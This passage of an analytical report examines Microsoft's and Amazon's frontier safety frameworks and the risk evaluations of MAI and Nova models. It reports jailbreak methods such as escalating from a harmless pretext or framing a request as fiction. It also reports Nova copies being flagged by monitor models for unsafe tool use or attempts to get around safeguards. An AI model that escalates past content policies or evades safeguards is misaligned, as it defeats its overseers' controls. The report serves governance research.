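That is about eight times Phi-4's total but only a fourteenth of the trigger. It excludes the reinforcement learning that followed, in which the model learned from feedback on its attempts at mathematical, scientific and coding problems. The framework's rule would also have excluded that stage, because it counts only pre-training.

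Microsoft AI wrote that MAI-Thinking-1 "does not lead the field", and its comparisons support this. The model solved 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.4%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 46.0%, compared with 75.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) placed MAI-Thinking-1 roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model.

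MAI-Base-2 was a much bigger project. Microsoft AI (2026) announced it on 15 October, and Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reported that pre-training took 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. At 80 billion active parameters, it would have needed more than 200 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. Microsoft AI wrote in its report on MAI-Thinking-1 that its main training runs typically use 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, MAI-Base-2 would have been trained on 40 to 80 trillion tokens and used roughly 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

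The chip figures support the lower estimate. Reaching the trigger in 38 days would have required each chip to average about 1.9 × 10^15 operations a second, nearly five times the rate assumed for the H100s. The newer chips might reach that rate with low-precision arithmetic, so reaching the trigger in that time is possible but unlikely.

MAI-Base-2 also shows the weakness of a compute rule that Microsoft acknowledged in the framework. Suleyman told staff that the model outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the training compute, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which relayed a Business Insider report. He based this on private tests that outsiders can't check, and Exame noted that the published comparison covered only models whose weights are freely available. If he is right, a model can match OpenAI's recent work and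 still stay under 10^26 FLOP, so staff would have to identify it through the framework's other two routes.

### Has Microsoft applied the framework to any of them?

Microsoft appears not to have published an assessment of any Phi or MAI model under its framework, or a rating of low, medium, high or critical for any of them. Its 2025 reports on AI governance describe the rating process in general terms. On the web page for its next transparency report, Microsoft presents MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2 as an example of safe deployment, but says only that it layered safeguards in training, testing, filtering and monitoring. Microsoft could, however, have published a rating in a document that attracted no attention.

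MAI-Thinking-1 is the best-documented case. Over fifteen rounds of testing, red-teamers ran more than 2,170 scenarios, each five to ten conversational turns long, to try to get the model to break Microsoft AI's content policies. They often succeeded by starting with a harmless pretext and escalating, or by presenting a request as fiction. The team used what it learned in training, and successful attacks in the highest-priority categories fell by about 22%. Microsoft's central red team and outside firms tested the model separately, including for misuse in cyberattacks.

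This was responsible-AI review. One of the internal benchmarks covered weapons, but it scored how safely the model handled sensitive requests and didn't measure the model's knowledge. Microsoft AI wrote that structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities and uplift were "out of scope for this release".

The statement doesn't prove that Microsoft broke its own rules. The framework requires the deeper tests only if the screening shows frontier capabilities, and MAI-Thinking-1 trailed the leading models on most of the published benchmarks. Microsoft may have screened it, found nothing that required deeper tests, and returned it to the ordinary review. If so, Microsoft could have reported that, but Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives neither a screening result nor a risk rating, and refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations.

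That leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the framework worked as designed or nobody used it. Knowing which would help explain why Microsoft wrote it. If Microsoft had written the framework for its MAI models, it would probably have mentioned it when the first strong one arrived, as Amazon did with Nova Premier. The silence fits better with Microsoft writing the framework to keep a promise, though it would also make sense if Microsoft regards screening results as internal paperwork.

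The releases of November 2026 make the missing ratings harder to excuse. InfoCity's *Microsoft выпустил ИИ-модель MAI Code 2* (2026) reported that MAI Code 2 reached 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in Microsoft's internal tests. The model therefore comes close to meeting the Seoul definition, which covers a model that "matches" the frontier, but it doesn't meet Microsoft's original definition, which requires a jump beyond the frontier.

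MAI Cyber 2 Flash is the more serious case. In *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), Microsoft AI claims that the model beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberGymE2E, at less than 2% of the cost per task. Microsoft sells the model for defending large bodies of code, which depends on finding flaws that an attacker could also use. A cheap model that outperforms one of the strongest available at such work is a natural candidate for assessment on the framework's cyberattack scale, even if its general reasoning is unremarkable and its training compute modest. The benchmark result doesn't settle the model's rating, because the rating depends on uplift, which takes a different test to measure.

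## Amazon's own models: Nova

Amazon is a better test case than Microsoft for whether in-house models prompted the frameworks. In February 2025, Microsoft had not yet released a large language model of its own, while Amazon was already selling models it advertised as frontier models and was training a stronger one. Amazon later tested Nova models under its framework and published results, which Microsoft appears not to have done for Phi or MAI.

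### The release dates

Amazon launched the Nova family in December 2024, about two months before its safety framework, and promised "frontier intelligence" (Amazon, 2024). At launch, customers could use three language models (Nova Micro, Lite and Pro), an image generator and a video generator. According to Business Standard, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke of "six new frontier models". The sixth was Nova Premier, the most capable, which AWS described as "still in training". Amazon aimed to release it in the first quarter of 2025 but released it a month late, on 30 April, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025).

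| Date | Main models | Published testing for severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Nova Micro, Lite and Pro | Red-teaming for weapons risks, without thresholds or scores |
| 30 April 2025 | Nova Premier | Verdicts at launch, scores in July |
| December 2025 | Nova 2 Lite, Pro, Omni and Sonic | Verdicts at launch for all but Sonic, scores for Lite in January 2026 |
| 1 December 2026 | Ergo | None mentioned in press coverage of the launch |

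Nova came close to the frontier but did not reach it. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025), a technical report first issued in 2024, gives Nova Pro a score of 46.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 58.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On competition mathematics, Nova Pro tied with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 76.6%, ten points behind Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nova Premier also trailed the best models of its day. Amazon reported that it scored 57.1% on the hardest part of GPQA, compared with 68.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 71.4% for GPT-4.5.

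By these figures, it is doubtful that Nova met the Seoul definition of a frontier model. But Amazon's chief executive had announced six frontier models. On a narrow reading of the Seoul commitments, a company owes a framework only once it has trained a frontier model, and the announcement made it much harder for Amazon to argue that it hadn't yet done so.

Amazon put its Nova models on sale in December 2024 without published thresholds, and it published the framework only when the Paris summit opened. If Amazon had thought that selling such models required published thresholds, it should have published them by the launch, so the launch didn't prompt the framework.

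### Weapons tests before the framework

Amazon was already testing Nova for severe risks by then. Its report on the first Nova models described work by three outside groups, each covering a different kind of weapon.

Deloitte tested the model for biological risks with 30 questions on scientific knowledge and reasoning that could help someone develop or use a biological weapon. Its team judged the answers for accuracy and for usefulness to someone who meant harm, then asked follow-up questions wherever the first answer was worrying.

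The Gomes Group, a chemistry laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, used a list of 39 hazardous chemicals that included controlled drugs and chemical warfare agents. It also asked the model to rate the hazards of 362 common chemicals, with five prompts for each (1,810 in total). Two further exercises tested whether someone could get dangerous help by combining requests, in scenarios about buying chemicals and mixing them remotely.

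Nemesys Insights covered radiological and nuclear risks. Eight specialists in two teams had six hours to plan how a non-state group might obtain and use a radioactive source, or obtain highly enriched uranium and move it across borders. Nemesys then ran scored prompts and uplift studies. With only two teams, any difference between the plans could easily have come from the people rather than the model.

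Amazon published no results from any of these tests. It said it had used the groups' feedback during development, but did not say what they found or what finding would have stopped the launch. Its only statement about cyberattacks was that its in-house red-teaming covered "all aspects" of cybersecurity.

Amazon wrote that it arranged the outside testing "in accordance with our commitment to the US White House", meaning the pledges of July 2023. In a separate passage on "Responsible Scaling", it mentioned taking part in the Seoul summit and starting a partnership with METR, but not the safety framework it had promised to publish, which was due in about two months. Amazon therefore didn't need the Paris deadline or a safety framework to arrange the testing. The framework added published thresholds and a commitment to act on them.

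### What Amazon disclosed at launch

Before releasing Nova Premier, Amazon had promised in its framework to publish information about its safety evaluation "in connection with the launch" of a frontier model. According to the passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, this information would appear in model documentation, "such as model service cards". For Nova Premier, Amazon included it in the technical report and model card published on launch day.

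In that report, Amazon concluded that Nova Premier was below the threshold for each of the three dangers in its framework. It named the benchmarks and the assessors (Nemesys for weapons, an internal security team for cyberattacks and METR for automated AI research). But it gave no scores for these tests, although the report contains detailed scores for mathematics, coding and video.

That is enough to keep the promise as Amazon worded it, since "information" could mean a single sentence. It is also good evidence that Amazon had reached its verdicts by the time of the release. But a customer reading the report on 30 April could not tell how far below the thresholds the model was. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* reported the scores in July, more than two months later. Its conclusion that the model was "safe for public release" came too late to affect the release.

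### Nova Premier and weapons

Krishna and colleagues, all on Amazon's Nova responsible-AI team, ran four automated tests. Two used multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. In the third, the model had to choose the correction for a faulty laboratory procedure in each of 108 cases. The fourth had 800 open-ended questions about mistakes in 11 real laboratory protocols, and another language model graded the answers.

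Nova Premier scored only slightly higher than Nova Pro on knowledge, rising from 0.63 to 0.66 in chemistry and by a similar amount in biology. It improved much more on procedures, rising from 0.10 to 0.23 on the open-ended protocol questions and by a similar amount in choosing corrections. The improvement on procedures matters more for the threshold, because a non-expert can look up facts but has trouble working out why an experiment failed.

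In the Nemesys exercise, the model refused 17% of the 120 biology prompts outright and partly avoided another 18%. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for risk, each on a scale of 0 to 10. The model wrongly answered 44 prompts. Krishna and colleagues put the rate of failed refusals at 61%, so the experts presumably thought the model should definitely refuse about 72 prompts.

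These ratings can't show whether the model had reached the weapons threshold. The threshold depends on whether a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, but experts who rate single answers don't observe non-experts attempting to do so. Krishna and colleagues announce "uplift studies" in their introduction but describe no trial that compares people with and without the model on a weapons task. Their "uplift indicator" prompts measure only the quality of the model's answers.

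The 120 prompts also covered only biology. At launch, Amazon had described further red-teaming by Nemesys and the Gomes Group. Nemesys's work covered nuclear facilities, including sabotage by an insider and an armed theft of plutonium, while the Gomes Group tested whether the model's safeguards failed when a prompt used another name for a chemical. The July paper contains no results from either exercise.

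### Nova Premier and cyberattacks

Krishna and colleagues first asked Nova Premier general questions about computer security, and it did better than Nova Pro. They then gave it 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a program or decode a file to recover hidden text. Nova Premier showed no clear improvement over Nova Pro on these. The chart of the results stops at 20%, so neither model can have solved more than eight of the 40.

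In one easy challenge, the model detected that a program was compressed, unpacked it and found the hidden text. In harder challenges, it usually described a correct plan but did not carry it out. In two cryptography challenges, for example, it explained how to reconstruct a key or forge a message but did not finish the calculation.

Krishna and colleagues think that this kind of failure probably reflects the model's safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". That explanation is reassuring for a responsible-AI review but troubling for a frontier risk assessment. If Nova Premier could have finished the attacks but its safety training prevented it, the test missed the upper limit of its abilities, which Amazon's framework is meant to identify. Counting only what the model solved in a single response also makes a low score more likely.

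Amazon's security teams ran the human part of the cyber tests. They worked with the model step by step to develop malware that common defences would miss, and had it search old versions of open-source software for flaws that developers had since fixed. The evaluators could check its answers against the known fixes, but those fixes might also have been in its training data. Krishna and colleagues report no scores for either exercise and don't say how many people took part. They conclude that the model has "capable guardrails", which again describes its refusals. No outside assessor reviewed the cyber tests, although Nemesys and METR reviewed the others.

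### Nova Premier and automated AI research

For the third danger, Krishna and colleagues used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks in which the model writes, runs and revises code by itself. One task was to repair a damaged language model. Nova Premier worked out the model's structure from error messages, but the repaired version crashed when the evaluators tried to score it. Another task was to speed up a training program. Nova Premier doubled the data processed at each step and made other sensible changes, but it never completed the whole task.

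METR reviewed the records of six tasks, corrected the scores for errors in the surrounding software, and found that every solution either didn't work or performed materially worse than the reference solution. This is the clearest of the three verdicts, since a model that can't finish individual research tasks is very far from replacing a research staff. METR thought better prompting or modest extra training was unlikely to change the conclusion.

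Krishna and colleagues also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked together or competed on a complex research goal. Other AI models checked each copy for unsafe tool use or attempts to get around safeguards, and scored its behavior from −2 (clearly unsafe) to +2 (clearly safe).

| | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| Copies flagged for review | 17.4% | 32.2% |
| Simulations with at least one flag | 33% | 56% |

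The newer model was flagged nearly twice as often. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to its more complex interactions and report that none of the flagged behaviour crossed a threshold. It could hardly have crossed one, because Amazon's threshold for AI research concerns whether a model can replace human researchers, and a model could break rules in every simulation without being able to do that. The framework set no level of rule-breaking in simulations that would require Amazon to act.

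METR looked at the simulation records too and saw no sign of sabotage or deception. But it noted that content filters were running during these trials, and recommended repeating some of the trials without safeguards in case the filters had hidden what the model could do. Amazon explained in its October 2025 report on AI governance that Nova filters a prompt before it reaches the model and an answer before it reaches the user. A test with both filters on measures the product that customers use, which is the purpose of the framework's second test, on safeguards.

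The paper therefore supports the verdict on AI research well, but it supports those on weapons and cyberattacks less well, because Krishna and colleagues never state a score or trial result that would have put the model over either threshold. They write that the definition of each threshold "is based on results from evaluations", and at launch Amazon had said its work with Nemesys was partly meant "to formalize capability thresholds and assessment metrics". Amazon was apparently still deciding how to measure its weapons threshold while testing Nova Premier against it.

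### Nova 2 and a finding of uplift

Amazon announced Nova 2 in December 2025. Its technical report gives safety verdicts for Lite, Pro and Omni, but not for Sonic, a speech model. Amazon worded these verdicts more cautiously than it had for Nova Premier. On weapons, it wrote that "current evaluations" placed Nova 2 below the threshold "while we continue our assessments". The framework calls for testing before deployment, and Amazon announced the models with some of its assessments unfinished.

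The fuller account came in January 2026 from Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. Nova 2 Lite is the cheaper sibling of Nova 2 Pro, but it is much stronger than Nova Premier on general tests. In a mathematics competition on which Nova Premier scored 17.3%, it scored 91.0%. The weapons-related scores changed far less:

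| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, biology | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Hazardous knowledge, chemistry | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Correcting a laboratory procedure | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Open-ended protocol questions | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

If the model refused some of these questions, its scores would understate its knowledge. The virology result is the most striking because expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on that test. Nova Premier had also beaten that average, but the July 2025 paper didn't include the test.

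Nemesys also ran a study with nearly 800 participants, many more than in its study of Nova Premier. It found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, where people using the model produced better scientific and technical parts of an attack plan. It placed the model below the threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring on the relevant topics.

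This is the closest any Nova model is publicly known to have come to one of Amazon's thresholds. It's hard to tell how close, since Krishna and colleagues don't report the size of the uplift, the task, or how Nemesys divided the participants. If Nemesys split 800 people evenly among the four kinds of weapon and gave half of each group the model, each comparison would have 100 people on each side. A rise in the success rate from 20% to 35% would then be statistically significant, but a rise from 20% to 25% would not.

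Nemesys concluded that the model was below the "overall" threshold for weapons. Better planning falls well short of reliably producing and deploying a weapon, so the conclusion may be right. But the framework sets its threshold at "a CBRN weapon", so a model that meets it for radiological weapons alone should count as reaching it, even if its results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are safer.

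On the 40 cyber challenges, Nova 2 Lite improved on Nova Pro by 7.5% (three more challenges, if that means percentage points). Evaluators also brought the tests closer to real conditions by using Hack The Box, a service that provides realistic networks for practising attacks. The model first worked alone, then with extra information where it had failed, and finally as an assistant to a person. Krishna and colleagues found only a marginal improvement in cloud security, "within 10% of human baseline", and judged the model below the threshold.

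The radiological finding is the best evidence that the framework has affected how Amazon releases a model. An evaluation under the framework found a problem, and Amazon added safeguards even though the model was below the threshold at which the framework requires them. Krishna and colleagues don't say whether the safeguards were in place before customers could use the model.

### Ergo and open weights

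These tests matter more for Amazon's newest large model, Ergo, because anyone can download and modify its weights. Amazon released Ergo, a model for coding and office work, on 1 December 2026. News' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reported that it has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Amazon had a commercial motive for the release. The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026) quoted Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip division, as seeing "a miss in the market" for an open-weight model from an American company with Amazon's reputation.

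Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on AI models, said that Ergo beat the open-weight models Amazon had tested but not the latest closed ones, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026). In Amazon's own coding test, Ergo solved 65.4% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%, according to Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026).

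None of this coverage mentions a result under the safety framework, though Amazon may have put one in the model's documentation. The result would matter more for Ergo than for any Nova model. Amazon dealt with Nova 2 Lite's radiological uplift by adjusting filters and monitoring on its own servers. It can't do that for a copy of Ergo running on someone else's computers, and it can't recall the weights. The safety of an open-weight model depends largely on what it can do with its safeguards removed, and the published Nova evaluations are weakest at testing this.

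### How far Nova explains the framework

The Seoul promise explains better than Nova does why Amazon published thresholds at all. Nova gave Amazon a practical use for a safety framework, but Amazon released the first Nova models without one. It tested them for weapons risks under its White House pledges, kept the results private and sold the models. Without the Seoul promise, it could have handled Nova Premier the same way.

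The Paris deadline fits the date of Amazon's framework better than Nova Premier's release schedule does. The schedule could explain a framework in early 2025. In December 2024 Amazon expected to release Nova Premier, its most capable model, by the end of March, and a company with that plan would want its rules ready in February. But the schedule does not explain why the framework appeared as the summit began. Nova Premier came out 79 days after the summit opened, so Amazon could have published the framework later and still had it in place for the launch. Amazon also had a reason to wait, because it had not finished working out how to measure one of the framework's thresholds.

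Nova explains more about the framework's scope. Amazon limited the framework to models it develops itself, and has applied it to Nova Premier and three of the four Nova 2 models. The weapons threshold follows from tests Amazon was already running on the first Nova models. The threshold for automated AI research doesn't, since the outside red-teaming Amazon described in 2024 included no such test, and METR found that Nova Premier couldn't complete even single research tasks well. Amazon more likely added that risk because of outside influence, perhaps from METR, which commented on the draft, or from the frameworks other developers had already published.

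## What other companies did

Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by the time the Paris summit opened. The eighteen besides Microsoft and Amazon range from small start-ups to Samsung, so whether they published is a rough test of whether the deadline led companies to publish. According to METR, twelve of the twenty have published a safety framework.

| When they published | Companies |
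|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Summer 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft, with a final version that August) |
| After the summit, by March 2025 | NVIDIA |
| Partial answers only | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

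Thirteen of the sixteen original signatories had no framework when they signed, and seven of those thirteen had published one by the end of the Paris summit or within days of it. The South Korean internet company Naver published in 2024, and the other six all published in February 2025. An even pace over the 265 days between the two summits would have been about one framework every five weeks. Google DeepMind, which already had a framework, issued a revised one in the same week that Meta published its first.

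Publication then almost stopped. NVIDIA had signed only three days before the summit, and an early copy of METR's list that already included Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks still listed NVIDIA as having none. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and twelve again in December. If companies had been publishing whenever their models became strong enough, a few more frameworks should have appeared over those nine months. The pattern fits a deadline better, because a company that had already missed the summit had little reason to hurry.

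### Partial answers and missing frameworks

IBM summarized its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists both separately because IBM's document isn't a safety framework for severe risks and Samsung's covers only on-device AI. IBM's response shows how little a signatory could do. Microsoft could also have summarized its large responsible-AI programme, and Amazon its service cards and security practices. Both wrote thresholds instead, either because they read the commitments more strictly than IBM did or because they planned to build stronger models.

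The six companies with no framework include Inflection, which said when it signed that it looked forward to discussing its framework in France. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu, still hadn't published one. No one seems to have rechecked the other four, and as of December 2026 none of the six is known to have published a framework.

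Mistral, a French developer, came last in that index. It told the news agency AFP that the ranking penalizes open-weight models, whose users choose their own safety controls, and that it complies with the EU AI Act (*Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*). Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give regulators a framework, so it may have an unpublished framework.

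A private framework wouldn't meet the Seoul promise to publish. Mistral's models have also become more relevant to severe risks since then. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reported that the company released Large 4, an open-weight model for finding and fixing security flaws, on 29 October 2026 after testing it with governments and corporate users. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said that once such a model is released, "it's impossible to contain access".

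Zhipu, a Beijing company now called Z.ai, has released its GLM language models since March 2021, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that in 2026 Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to allow safety testing, because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Zhipu changed this release because of a severe risk without having published a threshold. Amazon had likewise tested its first Nova models for weapons risks before it had a framework. In both cases, a strong model led the company to test for severe risks but not to publish the rules it would follow.

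### Sorting companies by promise and by model

One way to separate the effect of signing the commitments from the effect of having a leading in-house model is to compare companies on both. But there is no agreement on which companies had a leading model. The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies for its index using a leaderboard from April 2026, evidence of continued investment in frontier models, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia each had to be represented. It left out Microsoft and Amazon but kept DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time.

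| | On the index's list of leading developers | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and published a framework | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Signed, but published no framework for severe risks | Mistral, Zhipu | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Did not sign or publish | Alibaba, DeepSeek | Not compared |

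Five of the seven signatories on the list published (71%), compared with seven of the thirteen others (54%). Different decisions by one or two companies could have closed that gap. If Microsoft and Amazon count as leading developers because Amazon was selling Nova and Microsoft was training MAI, the figures become 78% and 45%, and in-house models look much more important. Since the result depends on how the two companies are classified, the comparison can't settle what led them to publish.

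Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, without a deadline. The British government's 2023 request for safety policies doesn't explain this, because it also went to Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which published no framework until February 2025. The three early publishers were training some of the most advanced models of the day. This is the best evidence in the group that having a frontier model can be enough to lead a company to write a framework. The evidence is imperfect because these companies also had many researchers who worried about extreme risks, and Google DeepMind published only days before the summit.

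The examples of Cohere, G42 and Naver suggest the opposite. None is on the list of leading developers, and all three published their frameworks after signing the commitments. The frameworks have little in common. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. It leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers research on these dangers immature. METR found neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting a release in Cohere's framework. The framework from G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, has both but covers only biological threats and cyberattacks. Naver's covers loss of control and misuse such as biochemical weapons, but has no capability thresholds.

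A promise can therefore lead a company without a leading model to publish a framework, but it doesn't determine what the framework contains. METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine common elements, including thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. Microsoft's framework contains all nine, Amazon's eight, Naver's five and Cohere's four. Microsoft and Amazon had more staff and money than Cohere or Naver, and larger plans for their own models, either of which could explain the difference.

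Mistral and Zhipu had models and had signed the Seoul commitments, but neither published a safety framework. So having a capable in-house model and signing the commitments did not guarantee that a company would publish one.

None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax) has published a framework, and neither have DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies that never signed. Among these five companies, nationality predicts the outcome and signing makes no difference, so the lack of frameworks from DeepSeek and Alibaba is not good evidence that the promise mattered. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese law already requires AI providers to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities, and criticizes Zhipu and Alibaba for deferring to regulation instead of developing their own approach. A Carnegie article linked from METR's list describes how Chinese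 companies, including DeepSeek, have made promises that mirror the Seoul commitments.

A better comparison would be an American or European company with a leading model that had refused to sign, but nearly all such companies signed. The closest case is Magic, an American coding start-up that published its *AGI Readiness Policy* in the summer of 2024 and joined the commitments only in February 2025, so signing can't explain why its policy exists.

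### The companies chose to sign

Magic also illustrates a problem with the whole comparison. Companies chose whether to sign the Seoul commitments, and those that did may have signed because they were already planning frontier models or writing policies for them.

Suppose ten companies plan to train frontier models, and all ten would publish safety frameworks whatever governments did. If governments invite only those ten to sign, every signatory will publish and no other company will, so the commitments will seem to have caused the frameworks even though they changed nothing. The real signatories weren't selected so neatly, but governments did seek companies out. The UK government announced that it and South Korea had "secured" the commitments, and half of the sixteen signatories had already agreed at Bletchley to give deeper access to their models before release, according to Infosecurity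 Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The companies chose whether to sign, which weakens the claim that the promise caused the frameworks. Microsoft was reportedly already training MAI-1 when it signed. Amazon launched Nova a little over six months after signing, so it was probably already developing the model when it signed. Both companies may have signed the promise and later published their frameworks because they were building their own models. If so, the promise and the models aren't rival causes, since the plan to build a model came before both the signature and the framework.

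The objection is weaker when applied to the timing. Meta, G42, Cohere, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had different models and release schedules, which would not have led all six to publish in the same month. Even if every one of them would eventually have written a framework, the common deadline they had promised to meet remains a good explanation for why the frameworks arrived together.

Eight of the twenty companies that signed have published no framework for severe risks, which is also evidence against self-selection. If companies had signed mainly because they already planned to publish, almost all of them should have published. Some presumably signed for the publicity or to please a government, or changed their plans later.

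### How good were the documents?

The Midas Project published its grades on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. Only six of the sixteen had no full framework at that point, so at least four had published one that the Midas Project considered incomplete. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. These were one advocacy group's quick judgements, but they show that some companies published frameworks on time that did not fulfil every part of the promise.

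SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, made a much more detailed assessment. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted areas. A framework received 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% for a partial answer with few details, 50% for a structured answer with important gaps, and up to 100% for an exemplary one.

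One criterion is whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept from each danger. A company could meet it by naming an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks and a number of deaths for weapons. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score for consistency.

Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, which was the median. The last column of the table below shows what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve companies' answers on each criterion.

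| Area | Microsoft | Amazon | Median | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 11% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 13% | 16% | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 28% | 23% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 25% | 21% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 18% | 54% |

Microsoft and Amazon both scored above the median on safeguards and governance, where they could draw on years of experience with cloud security and internal review. Both scored below the median on identifying and analysing risks, which they had to develop for this kind of document. Microsoft tied with Naver and Cohere for the lowest score on identifying risks. This pattern is consistent with companies adding a little new work to established programmes.

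The equal totals also don't reflect an important difference in what the two companies published about their models. SaferAI scored only the frameworks and ignored model documentation, so Amazon got no credit for publishing its Nova evaluations and Microsoft lost no points for publishing no ratings of Phi or MAI. SaferAI's researchers also checked whether a framework contained a process, not how good it was. Amazon could score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model.

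Other reviewers used different evidence and ranked the companies differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The website AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

SaferAI also had a conflict of interest, because it had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this in a footnote. Even if they scored the framework fairly, SaferAI's involvement may have helped G42 write what they would later look for. Leaving G42 out doesn't change the median, so the conflict makes little difference to how Microsoft and Amazon compare with the rest.

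### Hurried work or a young field?

A score of 18% might mean that Microsoft and Amazon rushed to meet a deadline, or that nobody yet knew how to write a good safety framework. Grouping SaferAI's scores by publication date helps somewhat to distinguish these explanations.

| First published | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% | 29% |
| Summer 2024 | Magic 11%, Naver 10% | 10.5% |
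| February 2025 | G42 24%, Meta 21%, Amazon 18%, Microsoft 18%, xAI 16%, Cohere 8% | 17.5% |
| After the summit | NVIDIA 16% | 16% |

Magic and Naver finished months before the deadline but did worse than the companies that published in February 2025, which suggests that haste was not the main problem. However, Magic and Naver are also much smaller than Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, so the comparison may reflect resources more than time. The early publishers did best, but they had been able to revise their work. For example, SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which followed three earlier versions, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

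Even the best framework scored only 34% against a standard borrowed from much older industries, partly because the field is young. When Wang and colleagues measured companies against the pledges those companies had made to the White House, the average score was 52%.

The field's youth doesn't explain everything that Microsoft and Amazon left out. Other companies wrote better answers to many of the same questions, which is why the best answers combined would score 54%. Some of those answers date from after February 2025, so Microsoft and Amazon couldn't have copied them all, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's first policies had been public for more than a year by then. Companies also had time to add reasons for their thresholds after the deadline passed, but Microsoft left its first version in place for a year after the summit.

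### What happened as models became stronger

Some companies with leading models have since weakened their frameworks. xAI's February 2025 draft included specific capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded the draft thresholds on cyberattack tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. METR still counts xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, so the two reviewers disagree about how much was removed. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results.

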